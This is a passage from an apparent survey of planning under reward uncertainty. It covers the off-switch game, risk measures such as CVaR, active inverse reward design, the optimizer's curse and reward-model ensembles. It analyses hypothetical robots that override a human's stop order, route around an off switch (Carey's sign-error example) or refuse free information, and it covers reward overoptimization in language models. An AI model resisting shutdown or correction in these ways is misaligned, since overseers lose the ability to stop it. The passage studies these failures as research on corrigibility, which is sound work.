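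Looking only one question ahead takes less computation. The agent in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) assumes that it will act immediately after the answer, and subtracts a penalty for asking from the reward it then expects. A language model proposes several questions, and the agent picks the one with the highest value. The calculation for the robot above also looks one question ahead. This approach can undervalue a question that is mainly useful for preparing a better second question.

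### The off-switch game

The engineer can also correct the robot by stopping it. The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gives a robot three choices. It can carry out an action whose value to the human is U, which it doesn't know. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and let the human decide whether to allow it or switch the robot off. A rational human who knows U allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, so deferring to her yields the larger of U and 0. The result is the inequality

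E[ max(U, 0) ] ≥ max( E[U], 0 )

The left side is the average return from deferring, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. The inequality holds because the larger of U and 0 is never below either one, so its average can't be below the average of U or below 0. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better.

Short has a U of 10, 6 or −20, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the robot proposes Short and the engineer stops it when U is −20, the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.8. This is 2 more than the average for taking Short without deferring, because the engineer prevents a loss of 20 that has probability 0.1. A mean planner that accounts for this gain has no reason to disable its off switch.

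The benefit of deferring to the human depends on treating her decision as evidence about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the human with lightning, which might also stop the robot but strikes without regard to U. If the human's choice were also unrelated to U, deferring could never have a higher expected value than the better of acting and switching off.

The incentive to defer is positive however confident the robot is, but it can be very small. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adapts an example from Stuart Russell in which a robot assistant called Rob considers booking a hotel for Alice. If the booking's value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60, booking has an expected value of 10 and deferring has an expected value of 18. If the range is −10 to 90, the expected values are 40 for booking and 40.5 for deferring. In the second case, Rob books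 without asking if interrupting Alice would reduce the value of deferring by more than 0.5.

Mistakes, like costs, can make deferring worse than acting. In the second case, suppose that Rob obeys what he hears but has a small chance of mistaking yes for no and no for yes. He then loses good bookings when he hears yes as no, and deferring is worse than booking if the chance of error is above about 1.2%. Neth uses this kind of case to distinguish deference from learning. An agent that treats what it hears as evidence can discount it if it is unreliable, whereas an agent that defers has to act on it.

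The human may also choose badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/η)), where η measures how noisy her decisions are. (They write this as β, which most of this literature uses for the opposite, reliability.) At η = 5, deferring on Short still averages about 6.6. At η = 10, the engineer wrongly stops a harmless crossing 27% of the time, and the average falls to 5.3, below the 5.8 from going ahead. The mean planner then goes ahead without consulting her. Their example is a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to an unaccompanied toddler on board. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

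Risk aversion can restore deference in this case. With η = 10, deferring returns about 7.3, 3.9 and −2.4 under the three reward functions, because even a noisy engineer usually stops a disastrous crossing. If the long route is closed, the robot can only cross, defer or stay. A moderately cautious planner with λ = 0.5 and α = 0.9 scores crossing at −7.1, staying at 0 and deferring at about 1.5, so it defers. The mean planner overrides the engineer. A pure worst-case planner stays, because deferring could return −2.4.

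### Refusing free information

The off-switch result is a special case of a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which Neth sets out. If an agent can learn for free which of several events has happened before it acts, it can pick the best action for that event. Given the event, that action is at least as good as the one the agent would choose now. So on average across the events, learning first is never worse than choosing now.

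The theorem assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth doubts that either will hold for AI agents. Exact updating is intractable in general, and an agent that gives any probability to updating wrongly should turn down free evidence in some situations. This applies to both mean planners and cautious ones. Agents that follow Buchak's risk-weighted theory can refuse free evidence even if they update perfectly, because they give extra weight to the chance that it will mislead them. Ambiguity-averse agents can refuse it too. Neth accepts that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity and may want AI agents to share their attitudes, but agents with those attitudes have no guaranteed incentive to learn what people prefer.

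The mixture of mean and CVaR also has this problem, and here it can arise even when the evidence isn't misleading. Suppose three reward functions are equally likely and the third gives −10 whatever the agent does. With λ = 0.5 and α = 2/3, two plans score as follows.

| Plan | First | Second | Third | Score now | Score once the third is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | −10 | −5 | 2.5 |
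| b | 4 | 4 | −10 | −5.33 | 4 |

At first, the tail contains only the third reward function, so both plans have a CVaR of −10 and the agent prefers plan a for its higher mean (0, against −0.67 for plan b). Once the agent has ruled out the third reward function, each plan's tail contains whichever remaining reward function is worse for that plan. CVaR is then 0 for plan a and 4 for plan b, so the agent switches to plan b.

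The third reward function gives both plans the same reward, so ruling it out gives the agent no reason to favour b and, according to Savage's sure-thing principle, should not affect its choice. A mean planner prefers a both before and after ruling it out. An agent that uses entropic risk also keeps its initial preference, whichever plan that is, because the third reward function adds the same amount to the average inside the logarithm for both plans.

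Suppose someone offers to tell the agent for free whether the third reward function is right. The agent can predict that it will choose b if the answer is no, and that its choice won't matter if the answer is yes. Its returns will therefore be those of b, which it currently scores at −5.33. Without the answer, it can carry out a, which it scores at −5, so it would give up as much as 0.33 in score to avoid being told.

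### Commitment and nested risk measures

One remedy is for the agent to commit to its first plan. It chooses *a*, learns that the third reward function is wrong, and carries out *a* regardless. Free information then can't hurt it, because it can commit to a plan that doesn't depend on that information.

An agent that maximizes the mixture behaves like a mean planner with a tilted posterior, so a natural way to commit is to fix the tilted probabilities at the start and update them by Bayes' rule. In this example they start at 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Ruling out the third possibility leaves 1/2 and 1/2, under which a averages 5 and b averages 4. The reversal occurred because the agent recomputed the tilt after each piece of news. Ties can still arise, as in the coin toss between A and B, so the agent may also need to remember its original plan.

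The drawback of committing to a plan is that the agent has to act against its current assessment. After the news, it carries out a plan that it would score at 2.5 if it started afresh, even though a plan that scores 4 is available. Many robots replan from scratch at every step to correct for errors, so they would abandon the commitment immediately. The plan also has to depend on the past. Han and colleagues describe a related technique for risk from chance events, due to Bäuerle and Ott, that adds information to the state so that maximizing the CVaR of the total reward becomes an ordinary decision problem. The larger state space makes the problem harder to solve.

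The alternative is to nest the risk measure, applying it at each step to the score of the next step. Han and colleagues choose this approach because it makes the agent consistent over time. In the example, the agent works backwards. If it learns that the third reward function is wrong, it will score a at 2.5 and b at 4. At the start, plan a is therefore worth 2.5 with probability 2/3 and −10 with probability 1/3, which gives a score of −5.83. Plan b is worth 4 or −10 with the same probabilities, which gives −5.33. The agent now prefers b both at the start and later.

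Nesting removes the reversal, but the agent would still give up some reward to avoid hearing the news. If it never hears the news, there is only one step, and plan a scores −5. A plan's score now depends on when the agent learns things as well as on what the plan returns, and a loses 0.83 only because the news arrives in two stages.

Nested measures can also make a safe combined plan look risky. The per-step CVaR in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* treats each step as if a new model had been drawn independently, so a gain at one step can't offset a loss at another under the same reward function. Crossing the terrain and opening the repair station have a CVaR of 6 at α = 0.6 when evaluated together, but only −4.5 when evaluated step by step. The nested planner therefore rejects this combination, even though it is better than the long route under every candidate reward function.

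*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* also calculates how much such an agent underestimates its prospects. At each step, the underestimate grows with α, from about 1.0 standard deviation of the remaining uncertainty at α = 0.6 to 1.8 at α = 0.9 and 2.7 at α = 0.99. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations, so a hundred times as much data reduces it to a tenth. The agent therefore becomes less cautious as it learns, even if α stays fixed.

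This property is attractive, but the theorem covers uncertain transitions with known rewards. It also assumes that the agent keeps observing every relevant action. A robot that always goes around the terrain collects no evidence about it, so it never becomes less cautious there. The paper's online algorithms address this by planning with a limited number of samples from the posterior, which gives the agent some chance of trying an action that the full posterior would rule out. Their total shortfall from the best policy is guaranteed to grow more slowly than the number of decisions. These algorithms suit an agent that can safely try things, but asking is a better source of evidence for a robot at the edge of possibly ruinous ground.

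### Two studies of active questions

Inverse reward design learns only from the designer's final reward function. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) instead asks the designer a series of questions, in each of which she picks the best of a small set of reward functions for a training environment. The paper illustrates the benefit with Alice, who wants a program to book her flights. She would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stopover and 3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her training data include a nonstop daytime flight for 7 dollars, which the program picks once her reward function penalizes stopovers. Nothing prompts her to mention overnight flights, so the program later buys one.

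The active version might show Alice two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One would lead to a 6-dollar overnight flight and the other to an 8-dollar daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, but her choice reveals how she feels about flying overnight. She has to compare inferior behaviours like these when the set of options is small, whereas a free choice among all reward functions would reveal only what she thinks is best.

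Mindermann and colleagues choose the question with the highest expected information gain. This is the agent's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the true reward function, which comes only from noise in the person's answers. They tested the method in flight selection and in a 10 × 10 gridworld, with a million candidate reward functions and 20 questions per run. After each answer, they measured the agent's regret when it planned with the posterior mean in 100 environments it had not seen.

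Even randomly chosen small questions led to lower regret than standard inverse reward design after as few as five answers, although large questions did better at first. Actively chosen questions did substantially better than random ones, and their advantage grew over time, probably because random questions rarely address the little uncertainty that remains. A quick method that builds each question one option at a time matched a search over 10,000 random questions. The planner used the mean reward throughout, so these gains did not require risk aversion.

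The answers came from a simulated person whose error rate matched the agent's model exactly, so the agent might learn more slowly from real designers. Like the original method, the active method can't learn about a feature, such as lava, that is absent from the training environment.

Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, tries to fix this by having the agent ask questions about the environments it encounters in deployment. The agent groups these environments into batches, asks the same question about every environment in a batch, and carries its updated posterior into the next batch. It plans cautiously until it has learned the reward function. Liampas compared two cautious rules for scoring each state. One takes the lowest reward among 10 or 100 samples from the posterior, and the other takes the mean minus 1 or 100 times the variance. Another planner used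 only the mean.

In 12 × 12 gridworlds, the original active method came close to the best performance after about 50 questions but never identified the reward function completely. The batch version identified it completely after six questions with five environments per batch and five questions per batch, and after a single question with ten environments per batch. These counts understate the person's work, because each question requires a separate answer for each environment. The batch version therefore needed 30 and 10 answers, compared with about 50 for the original method, which is still a large improvement. When Liampas introduced new features with each batch, the agent needed about 40 answers.

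While the agent was still unsure of the reward, the cautious planner's returns varied much less across the posterior than the mean planner's, and the variance was nearly halved when new features arrived. But the cautious planner also earned much less under the true reward function. It kept to very safe routes, and in some of the environments shown it stayed close to the start. Its losses disappeared abruptly when the agent was almost certain of the reward, which was also when the mean planner became optimal. Subtracting the variance once gave the best balance of the four settings.

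Lower variance is weak evidence of safety here, because most of these planners were designed to reduce it and Liampas did not report either planner's results in its worst environments. He calls the excessive caution "blindness to success" and notes that a planner with a large enough penalty might choose a harmful action because its reward is certain. A mean planner that could wait for 10 or 30 answers before acting would have avoided both the early risk and the early loss.

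In both studies, the agent's questions come on a fixed schedule and don't reduce its reward, so a cautious planner never has to decide whether to ask. If each question did reduce its reward, Liampas's worst-case planner could get stuck. It would already have a safe place to stay, so it would not ask about states with uncertain rewards, and without answers it would keep avoiding them.

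## When the posterior is wrong

The guarantees for mean planning and the agent's incentive to defer to a human both assume that the posterior is right. CVaR also measures the real danger only if the tail of the posterior is accurate. Even small errors matter, because the agent carries out the plan that looks best, and a plan often looks best because the errors inflate its estimated value. An agent that avoids every state it is unsure about never finds out whether its posterior was right about those states.

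### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that choosing the option with the highest estimate creates a bias even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are each worth exactly 0, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an agent that picks that option will get, on average, 0.85 less than it expected. With 30 options, the average shortfall is about 2. van Zwet and Cator (2021), in *The significance filter, the winner's curse and the need to shrink*, explain more generally that unbiasedness is a property estimates have before anyone sees the data, and it guarantees nothing about an estimate selected for being high.

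The bias is smaller when the options' true values differ. In their *Correction*, Smith and Winkler (2007) fix a simulation error that made the original paper's figures too low. For three options with evenly spaced true values, increasing the spacing from 1 to 3 raises the agent's chance of picking the best option from 73% to 98% and lowers its average disappointment from 0.54 to 0.07.

The agent's choice may still be sound. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the problem is an overly optimistic forecast, not a bad decision. If the errors are equally large for all options and the agent knows nothing else about them, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

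### Why a correct posterior mean escapes it

The remedy that *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes from Smith and Winkler is to combine each estimate with a prior and rank the options by their posterior means. If the true values have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², and the errors have variance σ², an estimate V has the posterior mean

V × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With a standard normal prior and noise with variance 1, an estimate of 3 shrinks to 1.5. Few options are worth 3, and noise has inflated the estimates of most that appear to be.

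Picking the option with the highest estimate does not bias these shrunken estimates. The agent chooses using only its estimates, and the posterior mean is already the average true value given all of them, so knowing that an option came first adds no information. With 30 options, the highest raw estimate averages 2.9, while the true value of that option averages 1.4, the same as its average posterior mean. Its true value is equally likely to be above or below its posterior mean.

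One argument for caution in the earlier online discussion was that an agent searching through many options will pick an overestimated one. This argument is weaker if the posterior is correct, because the posterior mean already corrects for the overestimation and a further penalty only lowers the average return.

If the prior is too wide, the agent overestimates the option it chooses. Suppose it assumes a standard deviation of 3 for the true values when the correct figure is 1. It then multiplies each estimate by 0.9 instead of 0.5, so an estimate of 3 becomes 2.7, and the option that looks best out of 30 turns out to be worth about 1.2 less than the agent expects, on average. A wide prior makes the agent too ready to believe that it has found an exceptional option, even though such a prior may look like a modest admission of ignorance.

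Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, points out that such an agent can't detect the problem from its own beliefs. It expects no disappointment because it bases that expectation on the same faulty prior. He would prefer agents with calibrated estimates, which nobody could improve by systematically raising or lowering them. But an agent becomes calibrated by comparing estimates with outcomes, and it rarely sees outcomes for extreme cases. *AISC team report* adds that the best-looking actions usually lie where designers have little data, so the agent depends heavily on its prior there.

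The width of the prior can sometimes be estimated from the data. If 30 estimates have a variance of 2 and the errors have a variance of 1, the true values must have a variance of about 1. Hierarchical Bayesian models make this kind of estimate systematically, and *The optimizer's curse* notes that Smith and Winkler recommended them, as did its author in a separate paper a year later. The robot can't estimate the width from a single kind of unfamiliar terrain, because it would need experience with other kinds that were once unfamiliar.

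### When a penalty on uncertainty helps

Subtracting k standard deviations from every option's score can improve a choice only if the agent knows some options better than others.

One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box holds exactly 50 coins, as its label says. The other nine hold 45 each, but their labels can be off by up to 19 coins in either direction, and the highest reads 60. Choosing the box with the highest label therefore yields 45 coins instead of 50. *Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse* shows the same effect in 1,000 simulated searches for the highest point of a curve, many of which ended far from it because one region had noisier measurements.

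Suppose an agent can choose either the best-looking of 30 noisy options or a familiar option that is certainly worth 2. With the prior that is too wide, the best-looking option has a typical posterior mean of 2.6 and a standard deviation of 0.95. An agent that plans with the mean picks it and gets 1.4 on average. A risk-averse agent that subtracts one standard deviation as a penalty scores it at 1.65 and correctly takes the familiar option.

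With the correct prior, the noisy option has a posterior mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the same penalty lowers its score to 0.7. If the familiar option is worth 1, the agent picks it and gives up 0.4 in expected reward. The penalty roughly substitutes for shrinkage when the prior shrinks the estimate too little, but it does harm when the prior is correct.

The online discussion left unclear where differences in uncertainty would come from. For reward uncertainty, they come largely from the occupancies. Only Short crosses ground that no evidence covers, so a penalty on spread separates it from Long. Whether it separates them in the right direction depends on whether the robot overestimates the terrain's reward, and with no evidence about the terrain, that depends on the prior.

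### Wrong probabilities

A posterior can contain the right reward functions but assign them the wrong probabilities. Suppose a correct prior would have given R3 a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.1, with R1 still twice as likely as R2. Short then averages 2.9, so the mean planner gives up 2.1 by taking it. If the correct probability is 0.05, Short averages 7.2, and a planner that goes around gives up 2.2. Caution helps if errors tend to be optimistic, and the optimizer's curse is a reason to expect this. A robot that meets many kinds of terrain and crosses only those that look safe will tend to underestimate the danger of the ones it crosses.

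Such errors, in either direction, also affect cautious plans less. Moving 0.01 of probability to R3 lowers Short's average by about 0.29 and leaves Long's unchanged. The definition of CVaR as a change of probabilities guarantees that a plan's average return under the correct probabilities is at least its CVaR, as long as none of those probabilities is more than 1/(1 − α) times the robot's own figure.

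The guarantee is much less useful if the robot trusts its evidence too much. Suppose the engineer says the terrain is not ruinous. The robot assumes she is wrong 1% of the time, but the true rate is 20%. The probability of R3 should fall from 0.1 to 0.027, but in the robot's posterior it falls to 0.001, about 24 times too low. At α = 0.9, Short's CVaR would be −1.0 with the correct probability, and the robot would go around. With the overconfident posterior, the CVaR is 5.7 and the robot crosses. A planner that gets its caution from the posterior loses that caution when the posterior is too narrow. Worst-case planning over the original list would still avoid the terrain.

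Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, prove a related result about robots that learn reward weights from human orders. A robot that plans with the posterior mean may act differently if it misjudges how reliable the human is. A robot that uses the weights that best fit the orders, without a prior, takes the same actions either way, because the mistake only multiplies all its estimated weights by the same number. This second robot is robust only to errors about the amount of noise in the orders, not about the form of that noise.

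### Tails that are too thin

A posterior can have roughly the right centre and spread while leaving out extreme losses. Suppose a correct posterior would include the candidate from Filan's objection about heavy tails, which puts the terrain at −100 per stretch and needs a probability of only 0.01 to make Long the better plan on average. A robot that represents its doubt as a bell curve, with the mean of 5.8 and standard deviation of 8.8 that Short has in the original table, would treat Short's return of −188 under that candidate as practically impossible, since it lies 22 standard deviations below the mean. (A sample with too few draws can lose the tail in much the same way.)

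The mean planner takes Short, which is the wrong choice. A CVaR planner at α = 0.9 scores Short at −9.6 under the bell curve and goes around. The bell curve understates how bad the terrain could be, but the moderate losses it does include fall on Short, as the extreme loss does, and they are enough to make the CVaR planner avoid that plan.

Risk-averse planning fails if the extreme loss is on a plan that looks safe under the posterior. Suppose the robot's posterior for the return from crossing a footbridge is a normal distribution with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1. The CVaR at α = 0.9 is 5.2, so the mean planner and the CVaR planner both prefer the bridge to Long. But if there is really a 1% chance that the bridge is a monument nobody wants robots to touch, in which case crossing it would return −500, the expected return is only 1.9.

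Assuming thin tails for the estimation error can also make the posterior wrong. An agent that assumes normal errors with the same variance as its prior shrinks an estimate of 100 to 50. If large errors are much more common than the agent assumes, an estimate of 100 is almost certainly a mistake, and the posterior mean should be close to 0. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves a related result for language models trained on a learned reward with a penalty for moving far from the original model. If the reward's errors have thin tails, loosening the penalty lets the best policies achieve arbitrarily high true value, but if they have heavy tails, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward with no more true value than the original model.

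### A mistake that every candidate shares

A risk-averse planner can hedge only between its candidate reward functions. If the true reward function is not among them, risk aversion helps only when some candidate also assigns the bad plan a low reward. For example, if the terrain is really worth −40 per stretch, no candidate is correct, but Short's reward under R3 is low enough that a cautious robot goes around.

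Now suppose another route, Garden, crosses two stretches of the engineer's flower bed. The robot has no category for flower beds and classes them as ordinary ground. The engineer would actually assign a reward of −30 to each stretch of flower bed, and the unfamiliar terrain is harmless.

| Plan | R1 | R2 | R3 | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.9 | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −48 |
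| Short | 10 | 6 | −20 | 5.8 | −20 | 10 |
| Long | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Mean planning, worst-case planning, CVaR, entropic risk and minimax regret all pick Garden. Any other rule that uses only the candidates' columns could do better only by picking a plan that no candidate scores above Garden. Under the robot's posterior, asking about Garden also has no value, because no answer the posterior allows would change the robot's choice. Learned reward models in an ensemble can share a mistake in the same way.

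If the flower bed were on the long route, the mean planner would avoid it by taking Short, and the cautious planner would drive through it. A cautious planner prefers routes with low reward spread, and a feature missing from the reward model adds none. Hadfield-Menell told Filan about his theoretical result that leaving features out of an objective can lead to arbitrarily bad consequences.

Even when the real reward function is on the list, a mean planner can still choose a plan that does badly under it. Demski observes that the function's probability determines how readily the planner trades it off against the other candidates, but doesn't guarantee it a share of the outcome. Suppose the real reward function has a probability of 0.4. A plan that returns 0 under it and 10 under the others averages 6, which beats the 5.8 average of a plan that returns 10 under it and 3 under the others. Worst-case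 planning does help here, since it picks the second plan.

More evidence may not raise the probability of the true goal enough. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if a person's action is best under both the true goal and another goal, the agent's belief in the true goal cannot get arbitrarily close to 1, however reliable the person is. If the action is the single best one under the true goal but tied for best with one other action under the other goal, seeing it raises the agent's belief in the true goal from 1/2 to only 2/3.

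Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal Demski was criticising, replied that a designer can build in further knowledge. If people's real reward falls steeply once some important thing is lost, and the candidate reward functions reflect this, the chosen plan will probably not sacrifice that thing. He agreed that the candidates must include the real reward function, and wanted so many candidates that nobody could reasonably worry about an omission. Demski expected candidates that fit the same data to agree on a lot, but doubted that this would be enough.

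### Missing and superfluous features

Suppose the robot must choose between Garden and Long, and the engineer tries to correct it by ordering Long ten times. Long's reward is 5 lower than Garden's under R1, R2 and R3, so under the usual model of noisy choice with β = 1, each order has a probability of 0.7% under each of them. The posterior therefore stays at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the robot still prefers Garden. All ten orders together have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²², which is strong evidence that the model is wrong, but the posterior doesn't reflect this because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another.

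Milli and colleagues simulated this kind of failure. In each round, a human who makes mistakes orders one of ten actions, and the robot either obeys or does something else. Ten features determine the reward, with weights that only the human knows. The robot infers the weights from the orders. In some runs it observes fewer than the ten features, and in others it observes extra ones that don't affect the reward. The simulations used the best-fitting weights instead of the posterior mean, so they are only indirect evidence about planning with the mean.

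With extra features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the correct model. It still earned more reward than a robot that always obeyed, and eventually did as well as possible. When features were missing, it obeyed less than it should have and could earn less than the obedient robot. This is probably because a robot with too many features can usually find weights that make an order sensible, while one with too few has to attribute the order to human error. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of a more complex model.

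They also propose a test in which the robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally and checks, for each one, whether the weights inferred from that order alone would have led it to the same action. A robot with an adequate model should pass almost every time. If it often fails, it stops inferring weights and obeys every order from then on. In the simulations, this improved the results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. The robot with the flower bed would fail the test because its model can't explain even one order to take Long.

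### Carey's sign error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) looks at mistakes in the program itself. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a type of assistance game.) The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, so the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54.

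The faulty robot is uncertain about the reward, but it takes the risky action whatever the human orders and whatever it learns about θ, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. Worst-case planning fails too, since the lowest value the robot considers possible is 2. Losses of 50 occur in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5 and makes it negative whatever the human does.

Adding an off switch to the game doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to lose reward by shutting down and ignores the order. Carey then tries several repairs:

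- A robot with a hard-coded response to the shutdown order earns 0.9 on average, since the human can order the safe action and then shutdown. But if the faulty robot can find a route around the state where the switch works, it takes that route.
- A large reward for shutting down makes the faulty robot shut down, but a correctly programmed one does so too, and nobody gains anything.
- A shutdown reward equal to what the robot would otherwise expect to earn works if avoiding the switch loses the robot a little reward. It fails if avoiding the switch gains a little.

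The theorems about deference assume a correct posterior, so they don't cover these cases. Carey chose the example's numbers to make the failure visible, so it shows that reward uncertainty can fail to protect anyone, but not how often it would.

He also finds a gap in the test that Milli and colleagues propose. Suppose the robot's model of the world treats two different actions as one, and the robot always carries out the worse of the two. The human chooses the better action every time, but the robot counts each choice as correctly predicted, so it passes the test and keeps choosing the worse action indefinitely. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will never shut down.

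### Too many parts to get right

Carey objects more broadly that deference in these systems depends on an entire prior, reward function and classification of actions being free of serious errors. The robot also needs a realistic model of human mistakes, and it has to identify, in its own representation of the world, the person whose preferences it is supposed to learn. Carey would rather have a small shutdown module that programmers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. He thinks such a design could be feasible but doesn't provide one.

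Hadfield-Menell conceded part of this in his answer to Filan. He described these models mainly as tools for analysis and did not claim that building current systems to follow them would reduce existential risk, because current inference methods can't track the kinds of uncertainty a truly advanced system would need.

A more direct reply is that cautious planning with several candidate reward functions requires less than planning with a single fixed one. A robot with a single fixed reward function can fail whenever that function is wrong, while a cautious robot can avoid a harmful plan even if most of its candidates are wrong, as long as one assigns that plan a low reward. Garden and the sign error show that this weaker requirement can still fail. A designer can also add a verified off switch.

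A mean planner needs accurate probabilities and candidate reward functions measured on a common scale. A worst-case planner doesn't need the probabilities, but its candidate reward functions must share a zero point, and they must cover the real dangers without including absurd ones.

### Varying the prior

When the prior is doubtful, robust Bayesian analysis uses a set of plausible priors instead of penalizing spread in the posterior. The analyst updates each prior on the same evidence and calculates every plan's average return under each resulting posterior. If the same plan is best under all of them, the doubt about the prior doesn't affect the choice. Otherwise, the analysis shows which disagreement determines the choice. For the robot, the choice depends on whether R3's probability is above 0.13, so the engineer knows what to investigate.

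Evidence narrows the range of answers, so the method responds to it more than a fixed risk measure does. Suppose the plausible priors for R3 run from 0.05 to 0.2, and an engineer who is wrong 5% of the time says that the terrain is not ruinous. The probability of R3 then lies between 0.003 and 0.013, and Short averages between 8.3 and 8.6, which makes it the better choice under every prior in the set. A CVaR planner at α = 0.9 that started from 0.1 now gives R3 a probability of 0.006, but it scores Short at 4.5 and still goes around. It plans as if R3 were ten times as likely as that, even though no plausible prior would make R3 much more than twice as likely.

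Without the engineer's answer, the priors disagree, and the robot still needs a rule for choosing. Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule picks the plan whose lowest average across the priors is highest, so the robot goes around. If it updates every prior and reapplies the rule each time it learns something, its plans can reverse over time, as they can with CVaR. Filan mentioned infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent plans for the worst of a set of distributions but updates in a way that keeps its plans consistent. He described this consistency as nontrivial to achieve.

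The analyst also has to choose a set of priors wide enough to avoid the original mistake but narrow enough that the results still help choose a plan. The analyst could vary the engineer's assumed error rate too. If it might be as high as 50%, at which point her answer carries no information, Short's lowest average is back at 2.9. The priors only redistribute probability among the reward functions on the list, so Garden averages 10 under every prior. The analyst would therefore report that driving through the flower bed is the best plan whichever prior is used.

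## Evidence from reward models for language models

Developers of language models often want a model to write answers that people would like, but they can only optimize a learned score. That score can be wrong in ways that developers can't detect by comparing it with the other available scores.

A reward model is usually a pretrained language model whose final layer produces a single score instead of predicting the next word. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training adjusts the reward model to predict their choices. Training uses the comparison formula from the first section, with an answer's score in place of a trajectory's total reward. It produces a single best-fitting reward function and no estimate of its uncertainty.

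Developers can use the scores in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO), training changes the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers normally subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' distributions over answers.

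Both methods can lead to overoptimization, in which the learned score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls. This is a severe case of the optimizer's curse because the search covers so many possible answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied it by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, then scores the answers they rate highly. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score in such experiments rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declines, and a similar rise and fall occurs in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

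### Three rules for an ensemble

Nobody can compute an exact posterior over the weights of a large neural network. A common substitute is an ensemble, a handful of reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The planner treats each member as a sample from the posterior. This approximation is rough because the seeds change only details such as the initial weights and the order of the data, so the disagreement between members may not match the uncertainty that remains given the evidence. Ensembles are also small, so they can leave out possibilities that the posterior includes. For example, five independent draws from the robot's posterior have a 59% chance of not including R3.

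Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for scoring an answer a to a prompt q with k reward models:

mean: (1/k) Σ Rᵢ(q, a)

minimum: the lowest of R₁(q, a), …, R_k(q, a)

variance penalty: the mean minus c times the variance of the Rᵢ(q, a)

The first rule is mean planning. The averaging argument still holds with the KL penalty because the penalty doesn't depend on the reward. The other two rules apply caution to each answer separately. A different member may give the lowest score on each prompt, so the minimum resembles the per-step minimum from inverse reward design and can be more pessimistic than any single member.

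Suppose ten reward models score the robot's three plans, with six matching R1, three matching R2 and one matching R3. Short has the highest mean score, and Long has the highest minimum score. Short's variance is about 77, so the variance penalty changes the choice to Long once c is above about 0.01.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), by Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), shows that all three rules are related to entropic risk. The mean and the minimum are its two extremes, and the variance penalty, which is the mean minus θ/2 times the variance, equals it if the scores are normally distributed. For other distributions the variance penalty can overshoot. At θ = 1, Short's entropic score is −17.7, but the variance formula gives −32.8, which is below the lowest member's score of −20. The variance estimate also has a relative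 error of about 71% with five members.

Hahami and colleagues also derive a formula by treating the choice of an answer as Bayesian inference. It has the same form as entropic risk with the signs reversed, so it favours uncertain answers. At θ = 0.1 it gives Short a score of 7.8, above Short's mean of 5.8. They choose the pessimistic version to protect against errors in the reward model. Their paper is purely theoretical. It clarifies what each rule assumes but doesn't test which works best.

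The cautious rules also need the reward models to use the same zero point for each prompt. Training on comparisons between answers to the same prompt doesn't ensure this, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores for that prompt doesn't change the differences between them. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixes this by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

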